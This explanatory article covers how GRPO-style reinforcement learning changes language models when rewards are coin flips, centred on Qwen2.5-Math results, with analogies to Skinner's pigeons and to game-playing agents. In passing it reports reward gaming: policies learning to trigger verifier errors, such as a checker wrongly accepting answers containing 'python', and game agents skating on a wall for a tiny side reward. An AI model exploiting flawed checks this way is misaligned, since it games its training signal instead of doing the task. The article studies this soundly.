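# What reinforcement learning teaches a model when the reward carries no learnable signal

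## How reward changes a language model, and what makes a reward uninformative

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring rule assigns the output a number called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. Developers use this method to make language models better at mathematics and programming, usually with a program that checks whether each answer is right. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced that check with a coin flip, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, still rose by 21 points. A coin flip carries no information about which answers are right, and researchers still disagree about where the gain came from.

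### How a reward reaches the model's parameters

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software draws one according to these probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy and write it $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

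*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier methods took the reward from a second model trained to predict human preferences. RLVR replaces that model with a program. For a math problem, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key; for code, it runs tests. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

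*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of RLVR into four steps. First, the trainer samples a group of responses, called rollouts, to the same prompt from the current policy. The checking program then scores each rollout. Next, the trainer converts the scores into advantages, which measure how far each rollout's reward is above or below the group's average. Finally, the trainer updates the policy to make rollouts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Because the rollouts come from the policy itself, this process can only reinforce what the model already writes occasionally. In the paper's mathematical model, a kind of solution with probability zero stays at zero.

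Most of the experiments on random rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor trained an additional network, often as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average instead. For rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ in a group of $G$ rollouts, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

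$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If four rollouts are correct in a group of 16, the size Shao and colleagues used, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, as they do in every group. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that, as a consequence, GRPO learns only from prompts whose rollouts get different rewards, so a problem the model always or never solves contributes nothing.

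Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a rewarded solution opens with a pleasantry and then works through the problem in Python, the update makes the pleasantry, the Python and the correct algebra all more likely, because GRPO does not identify which part led to the reward. Over many prompts, the updates to irrelevant parts should average out if those parts appear about equally often in good and bad rollouts.

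The trainer often makes several small updates on one batch of rollouts before sampling new ones, and the policy then moves away from the version that wrote them. The token probability ratio tracks this movement:

$$\rho_{i,t}(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the current policy gives to token $t$ of rollout $i$, given everything before it, and the denominator is the probability that the sampling policy gave it. GRPO adjusts $\theta$ to maximise

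$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right],$$

where $|y_i|$ is the rollout's length in tokens and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ by the nearer end of the range. This device comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), whose stated purpose for it is to remove the incentive to move the ratio out of the range. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token that started at probability 0.50 in a rollout with positive advantage stops attracting upward pressure once it passes 0.60. In a rollout with negative advantage, the downward pressure stops below 0.40. Clipping is idle at the first update on a batch, when every ratio equals 1. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so in its runs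 the rule had nothing to act on. Shao and colleagues made eight.

*DeepSeekMath* also subtracted a penalty, the KL term, that grows as the policy moves away from a frozen reference copy. Shao and colleagues set this penalty to zero, so nothing in their runs pulled the model back towards its starting point. This matters when the reward itself doesn't favour any direction of change.

### Why a coin flip has no average direction but still moves the model

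Leave clipping aside for a moment. The update for one prompt is then proportional to

$$g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

Each gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes rollout $y_i$ more likely, and the advantage sets how far to go along it, forwards or backwards. Now let each reward be an independent coin flip. Hold the sixteen rollouts fixed and average over all the ways the coins could land. The advantages always sum to zero, and the coin treats all rollouts alike, so each advantage must average zero on its own. Hence

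$$\mathbb{E}[g\mid y_1,\dots,y_G]=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\mathbb{E}[A_i]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)=0.$$

The result holds for a biased coin as well as a fair one. It also means that random rewards would not improve Qwen just because it is often right. A model that is often right receives most of its random rewards for right answers, but Shao and colleagues point out that most of its penalised answers are right too, so the two effects cancel. The cancellation is exact only without clipping, and whether clipping's bias explains Qwen's gain is disputed.

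A training run flips each coin only once, however, so it does not average over all possible flips. Suppose a group consists of two rollouts, one that reasons in Python and one in plain words, and their coins land differently. One rollout gets +1 and the other −1, so the policy shifts towards Python or towards words, with equal probability.

These pushes are also sizable, because dividing by the standard deviation gives any group with mixed rewards a mean squared advantage of exactly 1, whether the rewards came from a perfect checker or a coin. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected squared advantage for fair coins is at least $1-2^{1-G}$, which for sixteen rollouts differs from 1 by about three parts in 100,000. A coin flip produces a non-zero update more reliably than a real checker does. In an ordinary GRPO run with groups of eight on the MATH problems, *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports identical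 rewards within the group, which give zero advantage, at 58.77% of 16,882 training steps. With a fair coin, all eight rewards match in one group out of 128 on average.

If a reward favours the same habit on every prompt, the pushes from a batch of 64 prompts add up to about 64 times a single push. Independent pushes of equal size partly cancel, so their sum is typically only about 8 times a single push, 8 being the square root of 64. Over hundreds of updates, independent pushes move the policy in a random walk. Its average position over many runs stays near the start, but a typical run ends some distance away. Drift is a change in behaviour that the reward did not select for.

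Even average accuracy over many runs can change. Accuracy is a curved function of the parameters, so random steps up and down need not cancel in their effect on it. If $F(\theta)$ is accuracy and $\delta$ a random step with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$ (a matrix that records how large the steps are and in which directions they spread), then for small steps

$$\mathbb{E}[F(\theta+\delta)]-F(\theta)\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma),$$

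where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$, its curvature. Nothing forces this quantity to be zero, or positive. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, make a related calculation for random-reward training and find that the spread of the updates depends on the model and on the prompts. The coin has no preferred direction, but the model's own rollouts determine which directions the noise can take.

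### Constant, random, patterned and partly informative rewards

A constant reward contributes no gradient under GRPO. *ExTra* (2026) proves that if all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and so is the gradient, at every value of the parameters. Only the KL penalty remains, if the trainer uses one. Shao and colleagues trained a model with a reward that was always 0, and the model did not change. This makes constant reward a useful control, since any change when rewards are assigned by coin flip must come from the flips and not from the rest of the training setup.

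A random reward is drawn independently of both the prompt and the response. Mao and colleagues prove that swapping the answer key for a different one does not change such training at all. Chen and colleagues define the random reward as a fair coin flip, while Shao and colleagues also tried other odds, down to one in a thousand. At one in a thousand, only about one prompt in a batch of 64 yields any update. For that prompt, the single rewarded rollout gets an advantage of about +3.87 and the other fifteen get about −0.26 each.

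Some rewards have little to do with correctness but still follow a pattern the policy can learn. Shao and colleagues tested a format reward, which pays 1 for any response with a non-empty answer box, right or wrong, and an incorrect-label reward, which pays 1 only for matching a particular wrong answer. They call a reward spurious if it has little, no or negative correlation with correctness, a category that includes random rewards. This grouping hides a large difference in mechanism. Mao and colleagues observe that a format reward depends on the response and an incorrect-label reward depends on the verifier, whereas a random reward depends on neither. The format reward has an average gradient that pushes the policy towards answer boxes. If accuracy rises under it, researchers can investigate whether boxes help the model finish its solutions or help the grader find its answers. A random reward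 offers no such feature to investigate.

Most rewards used in practice are partly informative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. For example, some string-matching programs reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", and some language-model judges approve a response consisting of a single colon. The survey adopts a distinction between random errors, which are independent of the prompt and response once we know whether the answer is right, and systematic errors, which depend on some property of the response. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

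### Measuring what a reward reveals about correctness

Youden's index, $J$, puts a number on the information in a 0-or-1 reward. It is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate:

$$J=\Pr(r=1\mid\text{correct})-\Pr(r=1\mid\text{wrong}).$$

A perfect checker has $J=1$, and a reward given equally often to correct and wrong answers has $J=0$. $J$ is negative when wrong answers are rewarded more often than correct ones. The inverted reward in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which gives 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every correct one, has $J=-1$. This reward is misleading but still informative, because flipping its sign would recover the answer key.

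Rad and colleagues show that in GRPO the average advantage of correct rollouts exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. At $J=0$ the two averages are equal, so the update doesn't systematically push the policy towards either. The table shows this calculation for a prompt that the model answers correctly half the time. The error rates for the two realistic checkers come from a comparison on MATH-500 that Gupta and Joshi cite.

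| Reward | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | $J$ | Advantage gap, correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Rule-based checker | 0.896 | 0 | 0.896 | 1.80 |
| Language-model judge | 0.838 | 0.336 | 0.502 | 1.02 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (no update at all) |
| Inverted checker | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2.00 |

The coin and the constant reward both have a $J$ of zero, but only the coin changes the model. $J$ also does not measure patterns unrelated to correctness. If a model boxes 90% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, a format reward has $J=0.3$. Once training has taught the model to box every answer, the reward is constant and $J$ is zero. $J$ therefore depends on both the reward and the policy, and it can change during a run.

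Training can also fail when an otherwise good checker makes a systematic error. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. A model may therefore still learn a lot from a reward that carries no information about correctness, and only the constant and random rewards give it no feature of the response to learn.

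### What a higher score can consist of

A benchmark score is usually pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that succeeds one time in ten on every problem therefore has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@16 of about 81%. Training can raise pass@1 a lot without enabling the model to solve any problem that it couldn't already solve on some attempts.

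Elicitation means making a model use an ability it already has more often, rather than teaching it something new. For instance, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers before reinforcement learning and in over 90% afterwards. Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems or answers in a model's earlier training data. A model trained on a web page that contains a test question and its solution may return the answer without working it out, and a training run that makes it do so more often also raises the score.

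Policy entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta)=-\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

A model that splits its probability evenly between two responses has an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and one that splits it 90 to 10 has an entropy of 0.33. The entropy formula has no term for correctness, so entropy falls by the same amount whether the favoured response is right or wrong.

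## Pigeons fed on a timer, and superstition in people and game-playing agents

In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner reported that hungry pigeons fed on a timer, regardless of what they did, developed odd, repetitive habits, which he attributed to chance. Later researchers watched pigeons more closely and concluded that most of the behaviour came from the ways pigeons already look for food. The Qwen gains raise a similar question, because a model also has strong habits before it receives any reward.

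### Skinner's experiment and his explanation

*'Superstition' in the Pigeon* describes eight pigeons that Skinner kept at 75% of their well-fed weight. Each spent a few minutes a day in a cage where a clock swung a food hopper into reach every 15 seconds and held it there for five seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six birds developed habits so distinct that two observers' counts agreed perfectly. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body like a pendulum. The sixth made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. Skinner had seen none of these habits to any noticeable degree before the regular feeding began.

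Skinner's explanation relies on reinforcement, in which an event such as food makes the behaviour just before it more frequent. A pigeon happens to be turning when the food hopper arrives, so it turns more often. It is then more likely to be turning at the next arrival, which strengthens the habit again. Short intervals between feedings should help, because they leave less time for the bird to repeat the act without food. He found 15 seconds very effective and one minute much less so.

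Skinner fed one bird once a minute, and over many hours a sharp movement of its head to the left grew into a hop from the right foot to the left. When he stopped the food altogether, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. The hopping returned when he restarted the timed feeding. He then withheld food until the hopping died out again and restarted the feeding once more. This time the bird began walking about the cage instead, and the hop never came back. This change counts against the idea that timed food simply triggers one fixed habit in pigeons.

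Skinner saw that giving food every 15 seconds favours whatever pigeons commonly do 15 seconds after a meal, because their behaviour is fairly uniform just after eating and varies more as time passes.

### What pigeons do between feedings

In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) recorded what each pigeon did in every second between feedings, sorting it into 16 categories of behaviour. Four of the six pigeons received free food on two schedules, one every 12 seconds and the other at varying intervals that averaged 8 seconds. Each session had 64 feedings, and one bird went through 137 sessions. Two of these four birds and the other two worked on a schedule that delivered food only after a peck at a key.

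The behaviour between feedings fell into two classes. Staddon and Simmelhag call the first class interim activities, which included circling, wing flapping and moving along the wall. These filled the early part of the interval and rarely coincided with food. The second class, the terminal response, began about six to eight seconds after the last meal on the fixed schedule and usually continued until the hopper appeared. All four birds ended up pecking at the wall around the hopper as their terminal response. They first pecked there in their 1st, 8th, 28th and 38th sessions of free food, and none later switched to a different terminal response.

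How pecking took over is hard to reconcile with accidental reinforcement. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the hopper opening than doing anything else. Food followed this act more often than any other, so on Skinner's account it should have grown stronger, but it disappeared abruptly. One bird switched to pecking between its seventh and eighth sessions, though it had not pecked the wall before.

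Making food depend on a key peck changed little. The birds went through much the same sequence of activities, and Staddon and Simmelhag suggest that the requirement may mainly have determined where they pecked. They propose that explaining learning requires two sets of principles: one for which behaviours an animal produces in a given situation before any reinforcement, and one for how reinforcement then eliminates some of them, much as natural selection acts on existing variation. They offer a simpler explanation for pecking itself, called stimulus substitution, in which food makes pigeons peck and the passage of time comes to have the same effect because it predicts food. They acknowledge that this explanation does not cover every case.

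They also suspect that Skinner sometimes recorded interim activities, because early in training leaps and wing flapping can be much more striking than whatever the bird does just before food arrives.

### Observations that separate the two explanations

If accidental reinforcement explains the habits, birds should develop different ones, and an act that a bird already performs often should be more likely to become a habit because food will often follow it. If food instead amplifies behaviour that pigeons already have, the birds should resemble one another and return to the same acts after the experimenter trains them to do something else. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) tested these predictions in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* with nine experiments, most of which used four birds, a 15-second timer and a large chamber.

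In the first experiment, all four birds behaved almost identically. They often circled away after eating, then came back to the hopper wall, where they stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads and bumped the wall with their breasts. This pattern appeared within the first two days. In the second experiment, Timberlake and Lucas trained two new birds to peck the wall for food and two to turn in circles, then gave all four food regardless of what they did. The birds pecked and turned at high rates at first, so food should often have arrived while they were doing so. Both behaviours declined quickly, and the usual wall behaviour replaced them.

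Timberlake and Lucas next ran a test similar to Skinner's with his hopping bird. After 12 sessions without food, four pigeons stood almost motionless. When the timed food resumed, they returned to their earlier wall behaviour. Timberlake and Lucas then withheld food from four other pigeons whenever the birds lingered near the hopper wall. All four still developed the wall behaviour at first, and one kept it up. The others shifted towards standing to one side or circling, both of which pigeons had shown in the earlier experiments. Moving the hopper to the middle of the floor had a larger effect. Two of four birds circled the centre with their heads towards the ground, as pigeons do when they search for scattered grain.

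These results are strong evidence against accidental reinforcement as the main cause. They are also evidence against stimulus substitution, because the birds hardly pecked, although two of four did so in roughly a fifth of the observations after up to 50 sessions. Timberlake and Lucas conclude that regular food draws out parts of a larger food-seeking repertoire, and that the surroundings influence which parts appear. They could not say what purpose the wall behaviour serves in nature, but they note that it resembles young pigeons begging for food.

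Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, review the later evidence and reach a similar conclusion. Pigeons that have learned to peck a key for food generally stop when the food no longer depends on pecking. Behavior under timed feeding also varies by species, with doves acting much like pigeons and chickens almost exclusively scratching and pecking at the floor. Ingvarsson and Fernandez also note that Skinner's paper contains a single quantitative record and is otherwise anecdotal.

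Skinner stood by his observation. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extract from *Upon Further Reflection*, he says he repeated it many times, often as a lecture demonstration, and that each pigeon soon showed a ritual of "unpredictable topography", meaning nobody could predict its form. Timberlake and Lucas suggest that he mostly watched birds early in training, when their behaviour may vary more, though they had no strong evidence that it does.

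Chance probably still plays some part. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2023), in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?*, cite experiments in which three earned rewards were enough to keep pigeons responding after food no longer depended on it. They also question the idea that a superstitious bird cannot tell what it has caused. In a 1978 experiment by Killeen, a light went out either because a pigeon had pecked it or at random, and the pigeon then pecked one of two keys to report which had happened. The birds were right in 80–90% of trials, and they favoured whichever report earned more food. Gomes-Ng and her colleagues repeated the experiment with six pigeons and found that the birds judged least accurately when the event was a food delivery, as it was in Skinner's experiment.

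### Instinctive drift

Existing behaviour can also displace an act that reward does depend on. Keller and Marian Breland trained more than 6,000 animals from 38 species for shows and advertisements. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they describe teaching pigs to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" for food, usually four or five coins per reward. The pigs learned quickly, but over the following weeks they began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse. A raccoon that had to put two coins in a box spent minutes rubbing them together, as raccoons do when they "wash" food.

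The Brelands call this instinctive drift: learned behaviour moves towards the animal's instinctive ways of getting food, even when that delays or prevents the reward. Accidental reinforcement cannot easily explain this drift, because food followed the drop into the bank and rooting delayed the food. The Brelands allow that accidental reinforcement might explain one of their cases, a chicken that had only to stand on a platform for about 15 seconds but scratched at it the whole time, sometimes more than 10,000 times a day. Unlike the drift that coin-flip rewards produce, instinctive drift has a predictable direction, set by the species.

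### People and rewards they cannot control

In experiments, people develop superstitions less reliably than Skinner's paper suggests. Ingvarsson and Fernandez summarise a 1987 experiment by Ono in which 20 students could pull three levers while rewards arrived at fixed or varying intervals averaging 30 or 60 seconds, regardless of what the students did. Three of the 20 developed consistent superstitious behaviour.

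A useless act seems to persist more easily when it happens close in time to a useful one. In *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans* (1963), Catania and Cutts gave people two buttons. Presses on one earned a reward every 30 seconds on average, and presses on the other never earned anything. Many people kept pressing the useless button, often shortly before a rewarded press on the working one. Catania and Cutts then added a delay so that a press on the working button could not be rewarded immediately after a press on the useless one. The useless presses became rarer or stopped, which is good evidence that their closeness in time to the reward had sustained them.

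Lu, Teng and Zhang (2024) gave people far more possible actions in *The Development of Superstitions in Uncontrollable Environment*. In each of 100 rounds, participants tried to find gems by making up a sequence from four keys. The sequence had no effect, because the computer gave rewards at random, at an average rate of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% depending on the group. After attention checks, the two versions of the study had 281 participants. People felt more in control when rewards were more frequent, though this levelled off above a rate of 50%. They also tended to repeat a sequence after a win and change it after a loss. At high reward rates they tried fewer different sequences and stuck with familiar ones, which lowered the entropy of their choices. Ingvarsson and Fernandez point out that verbal reports complicate all such studies, because people invent rules about how a task works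 and then follow them.

### Game-playing agents and delayed rewards

Software agents can acquire useless actions too. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained five agents, each from a different random starting point, on a small video game called *Invest*. They used A2C, an algorithm that trains a policy together with a second network that predicts future reward. In the game, the agent collects coins and can hand points to one of three bankers, who disappear and later return with more. The green banker takes 3 points and gives back 5 after 30 ticks of the game clock.

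All five agents learned the same routine. The agent collects the coins, invests with the green banker, runs to a corner on the far right and waits there. When the banker returns, it runs back, invests again and returns to its corner. Some agents always choose the top corner and others the bottom one. The trip has no effect on the payout, and it lowers the score because the agent could reinvest sooner if it stayed beside the banker. The routine still averaged 69.6 points, more than five of the six planning programs the researchers ran for comparison. The best planner averaged about 190.

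A delay lets an irrelevant action gain credit because other actions fill the gap between the cause and the reward. Suppose an algorithm values each action by the rewards that follow it, reduced by 1% for every tick of delay. The values of investing and of the last step into the corner, one tick before the payout, are then

$$-3+0.99^{30}\times5\approx0.70\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.99\times5=4.95.$$

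The useless step gets seven times as much credit as the investment that caused the payout. Algorithms reduce this error by comparing outcomes with an average or a prediction, but the comparison can mislead when data are scarce. Take twelve plays of a simplified game. In two of them the agent invests and gains 2 points overall, and in the other ten it doesn't invest and gains nothing. The average is 0.33, so the advantage is +1.67 for each investing play and −0.33 for each of the others. Now suppose that both investing plays happen to end in the corner, along with five of the other ten. The average advantage of the seven corner plays is

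$$\frac{2\times1.67-5\times0.33}{7}\approx+0.24,$$

while the five plays that ended elsewhere average −0.33. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to go to the corner. Had one of the investing plays ended elsewhere, both averages would have been zero.

More data would normally reveal such a coincidence, but the agent's behaviour determines what data it gets. Once it goes to the corner after every investment, it no longer sees the payout arrive without the trip. Bontrager and colleagues also note that there is little pressure on the agent to abandon the habit. A useless phrase in a language model's written reasoning could persist for the same reason if it doesn't reduce the model's reward.

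Chance may not fully explain where the agent waits. Bontrager and colleagues assume that the agent first wandered off after investing and was in that spot when the reward came, and they compare it to Skinner's pigeons. They also observe that the walk to the corner takes about as long as the banker takes to return, so the agent could be using distance to predict when the payout will arrive. If each agent had settled on its spot by accident, the five spots should have been scattered, but all five agents ended up in one of two far corners. This favours the timing explanation, for the same reason that similar behaviour across pigeons counts against Skinner's account. Changing the banker's delay or the size of the board would test whether the waiting place moves with the timing.

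*Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes agents trained to play a team sports game. Every agent on a team receives the same rewards, and loses points when the other team scores. Agents therefore receive rewards for events they had no part in, which the report says makes them "susceptible to superstition". The developers responded by increasing the batch size. In the twelve-play example, more plays per update would make it less likely that investing and corner visits coincide by luck. The report doesn't measure how much the larger batch size helped.

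The same project produced a useless behaviour with a different cause. The developers gave the player with the ball up to 0.003 points for skating high on the wall, compared with 2 points for each goal, and the agents stopped playing and skated on the wall instead. The wall reward depended on what the agent did, so this was ordinary learning from a badly chosen reward.

### How far the animal analogy holds

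GRPO and A2C are policy-gradient methods, which sample actions from a policy and then raise or lower their probabilities according to the rewards that followed. These methods do not test whether an action caused its reward, and neither does the learning process Skinner described in pigeons. They can reinforce only actions the model already takes, just as food cannot strengthen a movement that a pigeon never makes.

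The pigeon dispute also suggests repeating random-reward experiments several times from the same starting model. If lucky coin flips alone changed the model's habits, those habits should change in different ways from run to run. If they change the same way every time, something other than luck must be responsible, such as a bias in the algorithm or a consistent effect of random steps on this model.

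In other respects the analogy fails. Skinner's timer resembles a constant reward more than a coin flip, since food arrived on schedule whatever the bird did. A constant reward leaves a model trained with GRPO unchanged, yet the pigeons developed habits. The pigeons also saw and ate the food, and on Timberlake and Lucas's account this set off their food-seeking behaviour. In the coin-flip experiments the reward never appears in the model's input, so if a random reward brings out a model's existing habits, it must do so through the training updates.

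Frequent rewards also affect people and pigeons differently from models trained with GRPO. Lu and colleagues' participants settled into familiar sequences when 90% of rounds were rewarded. GRPO subtracts the group average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so if nine rollouts out of ten are rewarded, each of the nine gets an advantage of only +0.33 and the other gets −3. Frequent random rewards therefore push the policy mainly away from the few unrewarded responses, whereas missing a meal only slightly weakens a pigeon's habit.

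Timing also matters less in GRPO, which spreads credit evenly over a rollout, so a token's distance from the final answer doesn't affect how much credit it gets. Skinner's explanation depends on food arriving just after the act, and in the *Invest* example the last step before the payout gets the most credit.

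## Qwen2.5-Math trained on coin-flip rewards

Shao and colleagues published their experiments in June 2025, revised the paper in February 2026 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, later that year. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Alibaba specialised for mathematics. The model's tendency to write Python to solve mathematics problems is central to their explanation of the results.

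### The training runs and their results

Every run used GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics problems with answers, and the main runs differed only in their reward. At each step, the trainer took 64 problems, sampled 16 rollouts for each and made eight updates, each on 128 of the 1,024 rollouts. A run of 300 steps had about 307,000 rollouts and 2,400 updates, and took about a day on eight A100 processors.

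Shao and colleagues compared a reward for correct answers with several weaker rewards, including a fair coin flip, a format reward and a reward for matching incorrect labels. To make the incorrect labels, they took the model's most common answer to each problem before reinforcement learning and kept only the problems where that answer was wrong. The model therefore earned the incorrect-label reward by making mistakes it already tended to make.

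The untrained model solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems with one attempt each. All four rewards raised this score considerably:

| Reward | Score after 150 steps | Score after 300 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer key | 78.2% | 78.5% | +29.1 points |
| Incorrect label | 73.6% | 73.5% | +24.1 points |
| Random | 65.0% | 70.8% | +21.4 points |
| Format | 71.4% | 63.2% | +13.8 points |

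On a test of 500 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so luck in testing cannot explain a gain of 21 points. But the results don't establish that a coin flip works better than a format reward. The format run was 6.4 points ahead of the random run after 150 steps and 7.6 points behind it after 300, because the format run's score fell in the second half of training. In May 2025, Nathan Lambert, a co-author, reported different gains in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*: 24.6 points with the correct answer key, 19.8 with format rewards and 15.8 with random rewards.

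### Changing the odds of a reward

Shao and colleagues repeated the random-reward run with the probability of a reward set to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001. In each case the score fluctuated at first, then rose by 15 to 20 points and stayed high. The probability affected how long this took but had little effect on the final score. They also did a run with a constant reward of zero, which left the model unchanged.

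The most surprising of these runs used a reward probability of one in a thousand, so only about 256 of its 256,000 rollouts over 250 steps would have earned a reward. The gain evidently doesn't require frequent rewards or an even mix of ones and zeros.

These runs are also relevant to the test suggested by the pigeon dispute. The model improved by similar amounts in all four non-zero settings, which suggests that something other than lucky coin flips favoured one direction.

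### Where the gains did not appear

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a much harder test with 30 questions a year. Shao and colleagues averaged the model's accuracy over eight attempts at each question. On the 2024 questions, training with the correct answer key raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.3 points. The format, incorrect-label and random rewards each raised it by about 10 points, or about three more correct answers.

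Most of this gain disappeared on the 2025 questions. Training with the correct key still had a clear advantage, but the changes under the other rewards ranged from −0.4 to +4.5 points. A 4.5-point gain is little more than one question, and Shao and colleagues caution that differences below about two points may mean nothing on such a small test.

The 2025 questions are newer than all the models in the study. Shao and colleagues speculate that these questions are further from what Qwen learned in pretraining, so spurious rewards have less knowledge to draw out. If random rewards had made the model better at solving problems in general, they should have helped on both years' questions. Alternatively, the model may have already seen the older questions, a possibility other researchers have investigated.

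Most other models did not show these gains either. Shao and colleagues trained eight more, including versions of Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2. Both OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat under spurious rewards and improved substantially only when rewarded for matching the correct answers. The Llama models improved little or got worse under spurious rewards, though Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did benefit from informative ones. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct at 36.8%, so both had room to improve.

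Random rewards were unreliable even within the Qwen family. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed more than 100 steps to improve and gained only 4.9 points on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. The random reward was the only one that did not clearly improve the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. Two Qwen models that had already been through reinforcement learning barely changed under any reward, including rewards for correct answers. Shao and colleagues suspect that the models' earlier training had produced the available gains.

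### Python that never runs

Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in most of its answers even before training, although it could not run the code. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning and measure it by counting responses that contain the word "python".

One problem asks for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3) in simplest radical form. The model writes the distance formula and then a short program that applies it. Without running the program, it writes the output as 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 14 decimal places. It then simplifies √117 to 3√13, the correct answer. Interconnects reports that OpenAI's o3 gets about eight decimal places right on this problem without running code, and that a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model gets the fourth wrong.

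The wording of a question affects whether the model uses Python. When asked to convert 999 to base six, it writes a conversion program and predicts an output of 4323 instead of the correct 4343. With 999 changed to 1,000, it writes similar code and gets the right answer. But when the same task is worded as expressing 999 objects using only the digits 0 to 5, the model writes no code and works out 4343 in words. From such examples, Shao and colleagues conjecture that the pretraining data included many mathematics problems with Python solutions, and that the model uses code when a question resembles them.

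Using Python was associated with higher accuracy in the two Qwen2.5-Math models but not in the others. The last column of this table gives each model's score when Shao and colleagues forced every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Untrained model | Answers with Python | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without | Overall score | Score with forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
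| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | – | 3.0% | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | – | 9.0% | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | 36.8% | 8.2% |

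The June 2025 version of the paper gives three different figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without Python: 28.0%, 29% and 35.0%. Only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%, given that 65% of answers use Python and are 60.9% accurate. The accuracy without Python for OLMo2-7B-SFT is a weak estimate because it is based on ten problems.

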